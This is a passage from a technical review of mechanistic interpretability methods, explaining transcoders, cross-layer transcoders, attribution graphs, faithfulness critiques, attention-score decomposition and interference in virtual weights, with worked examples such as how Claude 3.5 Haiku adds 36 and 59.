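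f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

ŷ = W_dec f

Here f is the list of feature activations and ŷ is the prediction. Each row of W_enc is the direction one feature reads from the residual stream, and each column of W_dec is the direction one feature writes back. Training uses the same two penalties as an SAE, so only a few features are active at once.

A transcoder has the same structure as an MLP, including the ReLU in the middle, but Ge and colleagues explain that it is easier to analyse because its hidden units are sparse enough to interpret, so each can be a node of the graph. The ReLU is then inside the nodes, and the edges between them are linear. The neurons of a simple MLP could also serve as nodes with linear edges, but Ge and colleagues assumed that neurons would be too polysemantic for this to help.

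The edge between two transcoder features at the same token is the source feature's activation times the virtual weight between them. Dunefsky and colleagues describe this as splitting the circuit into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. They trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

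When edges are linear, each edge's contribution to a feature's activation can be calculated exactly. In GPT-2 small, Ge and colleagues examined a feature that is active inside square brackets. An earlier feature for the opening bracket contributed 104% of the later feature's activation in a simple case, and 314% at a token just after a nested bracket had closed. Shares can exceed 100% because other edges are negative. Here, a feature for the closing bracket subtracted most of the excess.

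Ge and colleagues write the activation of a node u as

a_u = ReLU(Σ_v k_vu a_v)

where v runs over the nodes with edges into u, and k_vu is the weight of each edge. They point out that only one-step effects are linear. A signal that passes through another node on the way also has to pass through that node's ReLU, which blocks it if the node is inactive.

They also prove that an output node's activation equals the sum of the attribution scores of the nodes that have no inputs, such as token embeddings and SAE errors. This makes it possible to measure how much of the output a pruned graph accounts for without ablation, which can trigger backup heads. They choose the graph during the backward pass by stopping the gradient at any node whose score is too low. Earlier nodes' scores therefore exclude effects that pass through discarded nodes. On 20 indirect-object prompts, this worked consistently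 better than pruning after the backward pass.

### Cross-layer transcoders

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often appears many times in a graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a per-layer transcoder graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" that had a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. This is likely because the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so a model has to keep amplifying old information to stop new information from drowning it out.

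To merge such chains, the group, at Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The feature activations at layer ℓ are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where x^ℓ is the residual stream and JumpReLU outputs its input if that exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. The prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features of all layers up to that point:

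ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′, for ℓ′ = 1 to ℓ

All layers train together to minimise

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and it approximately counts them because tanh levels off at 1. λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. This detail later became important in the debate about whether CLTs are faithful.

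Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active features per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The Haiku CLT with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT shortened the average path between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

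Training a CLT takes a lot of compute. They estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 graphics processor. They think the rest of the method could also work with per-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, in place of the CLT.

### A replacement model for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues substitute the CLT's predictions for all the MLP outputs and call the result a replacement model. It computes its own attention patterns, and any error in an early layer affects the layers after it. With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts excluded the easiest cases, since they came only from text that the original continued correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a model that chooses a different token half the time is a poor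 guide to why the original made a particular prediction.

They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and its MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the CLT, and hold the attention patterns and denominators at their saved values.
3. At every layer and token position, add the difference between the original MLP output and the CLT's prediction.

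If an MLP outputs 5 and the CLT predicts 4.2, the third step adds a constant of 0.8. The local model then matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they match because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoders miss. The match is therefore no evidence that the CLT approximates the MLPs well, since error terms would also guarantee it for a CLT with random weights.

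The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the features active at each position, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is its weight in the local model. To get the weight, one adds up every linear route between the two:

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (W_dec,s^(ℓ_s→ℓ))ᵀ J_ℓ W_enc,t, for ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t

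The source reads at layer ℓ_s and the target at layer ℓ_t. J_ℓ is a matrix that combines all paths from layer ℓ at the source's position to the target, through the residual connections and the heads' OV matrices. Each step through a head is multiplied by the head's attention weight on the prompt. An edge that runs through attention is therefore linear on a given prompt, but its weight can change from one prompt to the next.

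The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, meaning its value before the JumpReLU:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

This sum is exact, but the activation function applied to it is nonlinear. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and incoming edges of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.4. Its pre-activation is 1.3, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 1.3. Removing the source of the 0.5 edge lowers the pre-activation to 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the activation drops from 1.3 to 0. The edge correctly gives the source's contribution to the pre-activation, but not the effect of removing the source on the activation.

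Thresholds also hide causes that work by keeping a feature inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and that features for well-known people suppress them. When a prompt mentions Michael Jordan, the "unable to answer" features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph, even though their suppression is part of why the model answers. The researchers found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, researchers would have a harder time knowing which inactive features to look for.

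### Pruning and reading the graph

One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that handles models with up to 14 billion parameters. With per-layer transcoders, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from a few seconds for its smallest model to a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter model.

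Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on each other node is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, N covers single edges, N² covers paths of two edges, and so on. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges.

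They describe these thresholds as arbitrary. For one acronym prompt, the 80% threshold left 55 nodes and a 95% threshold left 236. Another drawback is that taking absolute values makes two strong edges that cancel each other still count as influential.

A pruned graph often contains hundreds of nodes, so people usually group similar features by hand into "supernodes" to read it. For instance, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The simplified graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words. Features for "Digital" activate features for saying a word that starts with D, features for "Analytics" activate features for saying a word with A as its second letter, and these combine to activate features for saying "DAG".

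Two scores computed from the same influence matrix measure how much of a graph the features explain. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to token embeddings rather than error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to influential nodes comes from sources other than error nodes.

For example, suppose an output gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from an embedding and 25% from another error node. The replacement score equals the embedding's influence on the output, which is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The completeness score is higher, between the output's 60% and the feature's 75%.

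For a representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", the CLT graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had a similar completeness of 0.78 but a replacement score of 0.37. Errors can enter at more points along a longer path, which probably explains some of the difference.

Others have since reported comparable or higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The gap between CLTs and per-layer transcoders may be smaller than the example suggests. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares the two with the same number of active features. Its best CLT had a replacement score of 0.617, only 0.04 higher than the per-layer transcoders.

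Tracing fails completely on some prompts, though averages don't show this. When a user typed a request for malware in a jumble of misspellings and random capitals, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

### Testing the graph against the model

The scores measure how much of the local replacement model the features explain. To find out whether the original model works the same way, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in it and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. They call this agreement mechanistic faithfulness. In the acronym example, they set groups of features to the opposite of their normal activations. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA", as the graph predicted.

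These tests are less demanding than they may seem. The researchers held attention patterns fixed, and a direct edge is almost certain to pass because the graph and the test use the same fixed weights. The tests are informative mainly about indirect effects. For example, if A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A should also weaken C. The researchers also usually changed several features at once, at whichever layers had the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the output.

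To test the graphs' reliability more broadly, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The size of these effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph assigned. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly.

They also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Over the following layers, the direction of the effects diverged gradually, but their size could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect the errors in size arise because the local model's normalisation can't adjust. Larger CLTs reconstructed the activations better but were, if anything, slightly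 less faithful in these tests. The graphs therefore seem fairly good at showing which features matter and what they do in the next few layers, but much worse at predicting a change's effects through the whole model.

### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing attention makes the edges linear, but it also removes the explanation of where each head attends. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows that "Sally" features at the earlier token raise the score of "Sally". It doesn't show that an induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that this omission is arguably a step back from the 2021 work. They found many prompts where it makes their graphs "essentially useless".

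Kamath and colleagues added the missing explanation by expanding the attention score. If the query position has features with activations a_i and directions u_i, and the key position has features with activations b_j and directions v_j, the score is

Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term belongs to a pair of features. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score, and if either feature is absent it adds nothing. This is not an ordinary linear edge, since one feature's effect is a fixed multiple of its activation only as long as the other stays the same. The score must also pass through the softmax, so a head may attend to a token simply because the others scored lower. Kamath and colleagues can see negative contributions at the other positions, but have no automatic way to pick out the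 ones that matter.

Explaining a head's attention helps only if we know which edges that head carries, and an edge in an attribution graph can combine many chains of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal can leave each layer through one of the heads or the residual connection, which makes 13⁵, or 371,293, routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing SAE features on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, so they can divide its attention component exactly among the heads. However, this makes the edges through MLPs nonlinear again.

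Kamath and colleagues also tried multitoken transcoders. An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, describes these as a replacement for attention layers. Each feature has its own blend of the original heads' attention patterns. This avoids chains of heads, but they found that reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

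In the "Aunt Sally" example, the new method showed that the heads attended both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" in the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads, presumably because those heads otherwise compensated.

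Another case shows how much information can be lost when a graph adds the heads together. Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph had edges from fairly similar "banana" features to the features that determined the answer, and these edges didn't explain why the answers differed. The difference was in the heads that carried them. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set did so when it didn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the queries of both sets flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

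The number of feature pairs grows quadratically with the number of features, and one function can be spread across many heads. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for a small number of interpretable subspaces in which a head's queries and keys match. An alternative is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that after GPT-2 was trained further to make its attention sparse, explaining 90% of the attribution took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions.

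### The same output by another route

A more basic objection is that a transcoder could predict an MLP's outputs well while computing them differently. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits underestimating this problem when the field moved from SAEs to transcoders. Unlike an SAE, which only describes what the activations contain, a transcoder replaces a step in the computation. If it has learned a different step, it can predict the wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

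Olah demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. The layer has two ReLU neurons for each input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random, sparse inputs recovers these neurons almost perfectly. Olah then made 5% of the training data the same point p, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed an extra feature that detects and outputs p as a whole, which no neuron in the original layer does. Sparsity encourages this shortcut because p can then activate one feature instead of three.

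Such a feature could be misleading. Suppose it has the form ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and is the only one that contributes to the output on the point p. On p, it equals 1 and correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three places. If x₂ falls to 0.5, the feature and all three outputs fall to 0.5, whereas in the real layer only the second output would change.

Transcoders can diverge less than a model trained only to match the final output, because they have to reproduce every layer's output. Olah proposes comparing slopes as well as outputs. A layer's slopes are given by its Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalising the transcoder for differing from the layer's Jacobian removed the false feature from the toy model, although some of the other features were still slightly off. A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model, since superposition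 probably adds small effects to the Jacobian that an explanation should leave out.

CLTs have an additional way of diverging, because one feature can write to many layers. In a forum post from February 2026, Lange and colleagues (2026), *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which together detect the two differences. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It is active only if both differences are present.

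A CLT trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It had eight working features in the first layer. Four corresponded to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four detected that a pair of inputs was equal. This CLT amounts to a lookup table, and its graph would show the inputs causing the answer directly, although the real network needs the first layer's results to compute the second layer's. A per-layer transcoder also reproduced both layers perfectly, but it kept the two steps.

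Lange and colleagues trace this to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of all a feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. Four vectors of length 1 have a combined length of √4 = 2 instead of 4, so letting an active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty. Activating a new feature in a later layer would generally add more, so the training objective favours skipping intermediate steps.

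The evidence from real models is suggestive. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers.

They also compared the two kinds of transcoder on the text of the MIT software licence, which Gemma has memorised. Where the licence continues with "sell", the per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead. Suppressing them in an invented licence also shifted the prediction towards participles, such as "publishing" and "printing". They found no equivalent in the CLT graph, so the prediction looked like pure memorisation there. They acknowledge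 that the CLT could be right and the intermediate step could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders, because nobody knows the true circuit.

Ameisen and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph left out. They noted that the CLT would be unfaithful to the extent that these features also reinforce each other in the original model. A CLT is meant to merge a concept that persists across layers, but a persistent feature and a skipped step can look the same in its graph. Lange and colleagues suggest telling them apart by blocking the connection between the two layers in the original model. If the behaviour remains, the layers were probably just repeating the same information.

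One commenter on the post argued that a different mechanism matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for a test with inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues replied that two algorithms for multiplication can agree on every input and still be different. The distinction matters to someone who wants to know whether a model reasons through intermediate steps, even if no prediction is wrong. Another commenter had tried one proposed remedy, penalising each layer's decoder separately, on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers. The paper version, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also describes the evidence from real models as preliminary.

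Per-layer transcoders may also be unfaithful to the MLPs they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the Jacobians of the two. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of it came from features that closely copy single neurons, and the other features together reached about 0.05.

The neuron-like features were also more stable across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each, differing only in their random starting points. About 22,000 features from one had a close match in the other, and roughly half of these were copies of neurons. In preliminary tests on two CLTs, the features that relied most on writing to later layers tended to be the least like any neuron, which fits the concern about skipped steps.

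They also kept only the strongest neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the result. This reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders were also better at representing very specific things. When they looked for a detector for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was.

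These results don't prove that the other features are fictitious. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured only the effects of tiny changes, and Olah's point about superposition means that the ideal similarity is probably below 1. But a score near 0.05 is hard to attribute to superposition alone, and is a reason to doubt an edge between two features that score that low until someone has tested it in the original model.

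## One prompt, one task or every input

Even an attribution graph that passes every test describes only one prompt. For example, a graph might show how a model completes the acronym "NDAG". The model may well complete other acronyms the same way, but researchers would have to check that separately.

Researchers make claims about circuits at three scopes. A local circuit describes the computation on one prompt, such as "36+59=". A task-level circuit describes what the model does across a dataset, such as a thousand addition problems. A global circuit describes connections that hold on every input, including prompts that have nothing to do with addition. Wider claims are more useful because they predict what the model will do with prompts nobody has tried, but they are harder to establish.

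The word "local" has two other meanings. Ge and colleagues use it for a circuit that explains why an intermediate feature is active, rather than why the model gave a certain output. Their circuit for the feature that is active inside square brackets, for example, covers only part of the network, but it may hold on many inputs because the weights between features stay the same. On a new input, they expect a feature to be active whenever its main source is, unless another feature suppresses it. In the bracket circuit, one attention head carries an average of 84% of the opening bracket's contribution, so that head also has to attend to the bracket. It seems to do so whatever the current token is.

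"Local" can also mean accurate near one set of activations. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and departs from it farther away. For example, the line 6x − 9 touches the curve x² at x = 3. At 3.1 the line gives 9.6, close to the true 9.61, but at 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. An attribution graph is local in this way and also covers only one prompt. It isn't local in Ge and colleagues' sense, because it runs from the input to the output.

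### Traces of a single run

An attribution graph depends on the activations and attention patterns of one run, so the edge between two features can have a different strength on another prompt.

In an August 2025 review of circuit research from several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors call these graphs "execution traces". In software, a trace lists the steps a program took on one input, but not the branches it would have taken on another. Similarly, an attribution graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 or gets from Dallas to Austin, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers or stores facts in general. Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging graphs from many prompts, or training new kinds of replacement model that preserve the relationships between inputs.

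### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good task for going from one prompt to many, because researchers can list every problem of a given size. Ameisen and colleagues used the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature, they drew a 100 × 100 grid showing the problems on which it was active. A feature for a certain sum appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for the last digit of one number appears as evenly spaced stripes. Within this set, the grid completely describes when the feature is active.

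They first traced Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The graph had three main paths, which ran in parallel:

- The last-digit path combined "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to activate features for sums ending in 5.
- The low-precision path used rough sizes, such as "around 30", to estimate the size of the sum.
- The medium-precision path helped narrow the estimate, with features for sums near 92.

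A number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. To test this account, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their normal activations. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98 with high confidence, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The match with 9 + 9 may not reflect a general rule, because when the researchers suppressed "ends in 9" instead, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

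The last-digit path includes "lookup table" features, each of which detects a combination such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The model needs an intermediate step like this because a feature adds up the contributions of the two numbers and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a single feature detected a sum of 5 directly, so that it was active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals on those two problems add up to the same amount as its totals on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both pairs of problems contain the same numbers in the same places. The first two totals both exceed the threshold, so at least one of the other two must as well, and the feature would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6.

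### From one problem to 10,000

To test whether the account held for other problems, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems and examined the fixed weights between them. For their 18-layer model, they published a graph of the weights connecting 2,931 features that are prominent in addition problems. Most of the connections made sense. For instance, features for numbers ending in 5 received input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The graph for 36 + 59 was therefore one case of a more general pattern.

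The weights in this larger graph apply to every input, but the researchers used addition problems to choose the features and interpret them, so the evidence for their interpretation still comes from one task. When they had relied on ordinary text without the grids, they had mislabelled many features. For example, they had thought a feature for 6 + 9 detected any sum ending in 5. In most other domains, nobody can list all the inputs to catch such mistakes.

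Around the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition by starting from how models represent numbers. They found evidence that models arrange numbers in a helix and add them by trigonometry. Last digits illustrate the circular part. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The same rule works for all 100 pairs of digits, while a lookup table needs an entry for each.

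Ameisen and colleagues considered the two accounts complementary, with their features showing high- and low-precision versions of the same method. They also noted that some important features, such as those for sums starting with 9, don't fit a description in terms of repeating cycles. But in the August 2025 review, Ameisen and coauthors noted that attribution graphs don't seem to recover the helix. They suggested that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. If the model adds angles, a table of features could predict every answer without revealing that rule. Merging more graphs made of the same features might not reveal it either.

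### Global weights and interference

Addition worked partly because it involves relatively few features. A global circuit would need weights between all of them. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can influence a later one directly through the residual stream, through attention heads, or through other features. Only the first route has a fixed strength per unit of activation. For source s and target t, this virtual weight is

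V_st = (Σ_ℓ W_dec,s^(ℓ_s→ℓ)) · W_enc,t, for ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t

The virtual weight from a source to a target is the dot product of two vectors: the sum of everything the source writes before the target's layer, and the direction the target reads. If the source writes (1, 2) in one layer and (0, −1) in the next, and the target reads (3, 1), the virtual weight is (1, 1) · (3, 1) = 4. An edge in an attribution graph is this weight times the source's activation, plus any contribution through attention.

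Many of these weights are hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games in the 18-layer model, and found that many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Some pairs of features have large virtual weights but are never active together on real text, so the weights between them have no effect there.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain this as a consequence of superposition. If features share dimensions, the weights between them must too. For example, in the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, a circuit that copies each feature should have a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. Because the directions overlap, 20 of the 25 virtual weights are interference, and 10 of those, at −0.81, are nearly as large in magnitude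 as the real ones.

Olah and colleagues also trained toy models in which real and interference weights overlapped in size, so a researcher couldn't separate them by discarding the small ones. They considered two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight and its ideal value, so a weight of 0.9 that should be 1 contains −0.1 of interference. Under the second, a weight counts as real if removing it would raise the loss, even if its value is slightly off, as 0.9 is here.

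According to the same note, the group turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference. A weight between two features that are never active together can't appear on any prompt's graph.

### Weighting by what is active together

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by using data on which features are active together. Their first correction is the expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also used. For a source i and a target j with activations a_i and a_j, it is

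ERA = V_ij × E[a_i if a_j > 0, otherwise 0]

where E is the average over many tokens. Their second correction, target-weighted ERA (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have unrelated causes:

TWERA = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Suppose the source has activations of 2, 0, 4 and 0 over four tokens, and the target has activations of 3, 1, 0 and 0. If the virtual weight is 0.5, ERA is 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25, and TWERA is 0.5 × 1.5/1 = 0.75. The third token adds nothing to either score because the target is inactive there.

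This makes both scores poor at detecting inhibition. If the weight were −0.5, the source might have kept the target inactive on the third token, but neither score would count it. Both also leave out connections through attention.

Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA removed many unrelated ones and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. But some extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores because the features they connect were so often active together. A weight of 0.01 with a co-activation factor of 50 scores the same as a weight of 0.5 with a factor of 1. TWERA can therefore reflect which features occur together more than how strongly the model connects them. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Insights* that TWERA also depends on the dataset. It summarizes many local computations, although the dataset can be much broader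 than a single task.

TWERA can still be useful. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two features that both seemed to be about the word "green". TWERA linked one to features for colour codes and the other to features for naming colours. Suppressing the colour-naming feature changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from "green" to "red", while suppressing the colour-code feature did not affect the answer.

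The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked it to predict which feature in each group would change the answer to a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding each feature's strongest connections, as measured by TWERA, improved the score to 0.381. The improvement is modest and ten groups is a small sample, but the result suggests that the connections contain information missing from the usual descriptions.

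### Every weight in a tiny model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained model small enough to measure thoroughly. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation step, so every path between nonlinearities is a fixed product of matrices.

In one study, researchers replaced a model's MLP with a transcoder and wrote out a separate weight for every connection between tokens, positions, features and predicted tokens, including connections through attention. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The number is so large because the original model reuses its parameters. For example, its nearly 17 million direct weights from one token to another are all computed from two matrices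 with about 2 million entries in total.

This model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where it has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The example doesn't depend on the transcoder having found the right features, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

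Turner and colleagues scored weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that promotes token j, they estimate this as

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the source's activation and p_j is the probability the model gives to token j. Large weights can be ineffective if they promote tokens that are never plausible. With s equal to 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.001 scores about 0.002, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.125.

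A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when it is removed. Removing the smaller weight in this example raises the loss by 0.62 when token j is the right answer and lowers it by 0.38 when j is wrong, so the weight is helpful if j is right more than 38% of the time. Because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, Turner and colleagues needed a lot of data to tell which were helpful overall. They measured effectiveness for all the weights, but helpfulness mostly for samples of them.

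The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved it down the list and raised "E" to second place. In other cases the largest weights were already helpful. A feature for Chinese text, for example, had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. So the size of a virtual weight alone doesn't show whether it matters.

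Effectiveness also helped to explain a feature that is active on line breaks in code. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, but these and the position signals arriving through attention added up to a roughly constant amount. The more effective weights were negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention provides the information that the text is code, and the negative weights stop the feature from being active on whitespace other than line breaks, a kind of inhibition that ERA and TWERA can miss.

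Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1% on a typical prediction. Removing 85% raised it by a little under 0.1 nats. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, made performance much worse.

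After the 85% cut, about 50 million weights remain, far too many for anyone to read. Even a perfect measure of helpfulness would leave too many. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average. Preserving 90% of their total helpfulness would require keeping an estimated 2.4% of all the weights, or about 8 million. Preserving 99% would require 13.6%, or about 45 million. These estimates ignore the effect of removing many weights together.

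Turner and colleagues conclude that the main problem is probably the choice of nodes rather than the method of scoring weights. A model might look dense when described in terms of individual tokens, but much sparser in terms of groups such as languages or parts of speech. That would be encouraging, but they haven't found such a description. It is also unclear how closely a larger model would resemble this one, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. Editing the model's matrices to remove the "utions" weight would also generally change other connections, because the virtual weights aren't separate parts of the model.

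### Comparing weights with traces

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared virtual weights with attribution graphs in models including GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Many of the strongest weights matched edges in the graphs for relevant prompts, but some of these connections didn't hold in other contexts. They therefore use the weights to suggest what a feature responds to, then run the model to check.

Their method, WeightLens, keeps only connections that are much stronger than the rest. It uses these to list tokens that should activate a feature, then keeps the tokens that do. For features that respond to particular tokens, its descriptions were as good as or better than those from methods based on activations over a large dataset. But the check doesn't cover the tokens that a feature promotes in the output, which is where errors like "utions" would occur.

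Many features also depend on context, so their weights alone can't explain them. For such a feature, a companion method called CircuitLens collects inputs that activate it and groups them by what contributed to each activation. This can reveal that a single feature activates for several reasons, which might be hard to tell apart if all the inputs were averaged together.

### Families of circuits

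Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to whole circuits in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They wrote 3,000 prompts for the indirect-object task, using 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, and traced a circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly.

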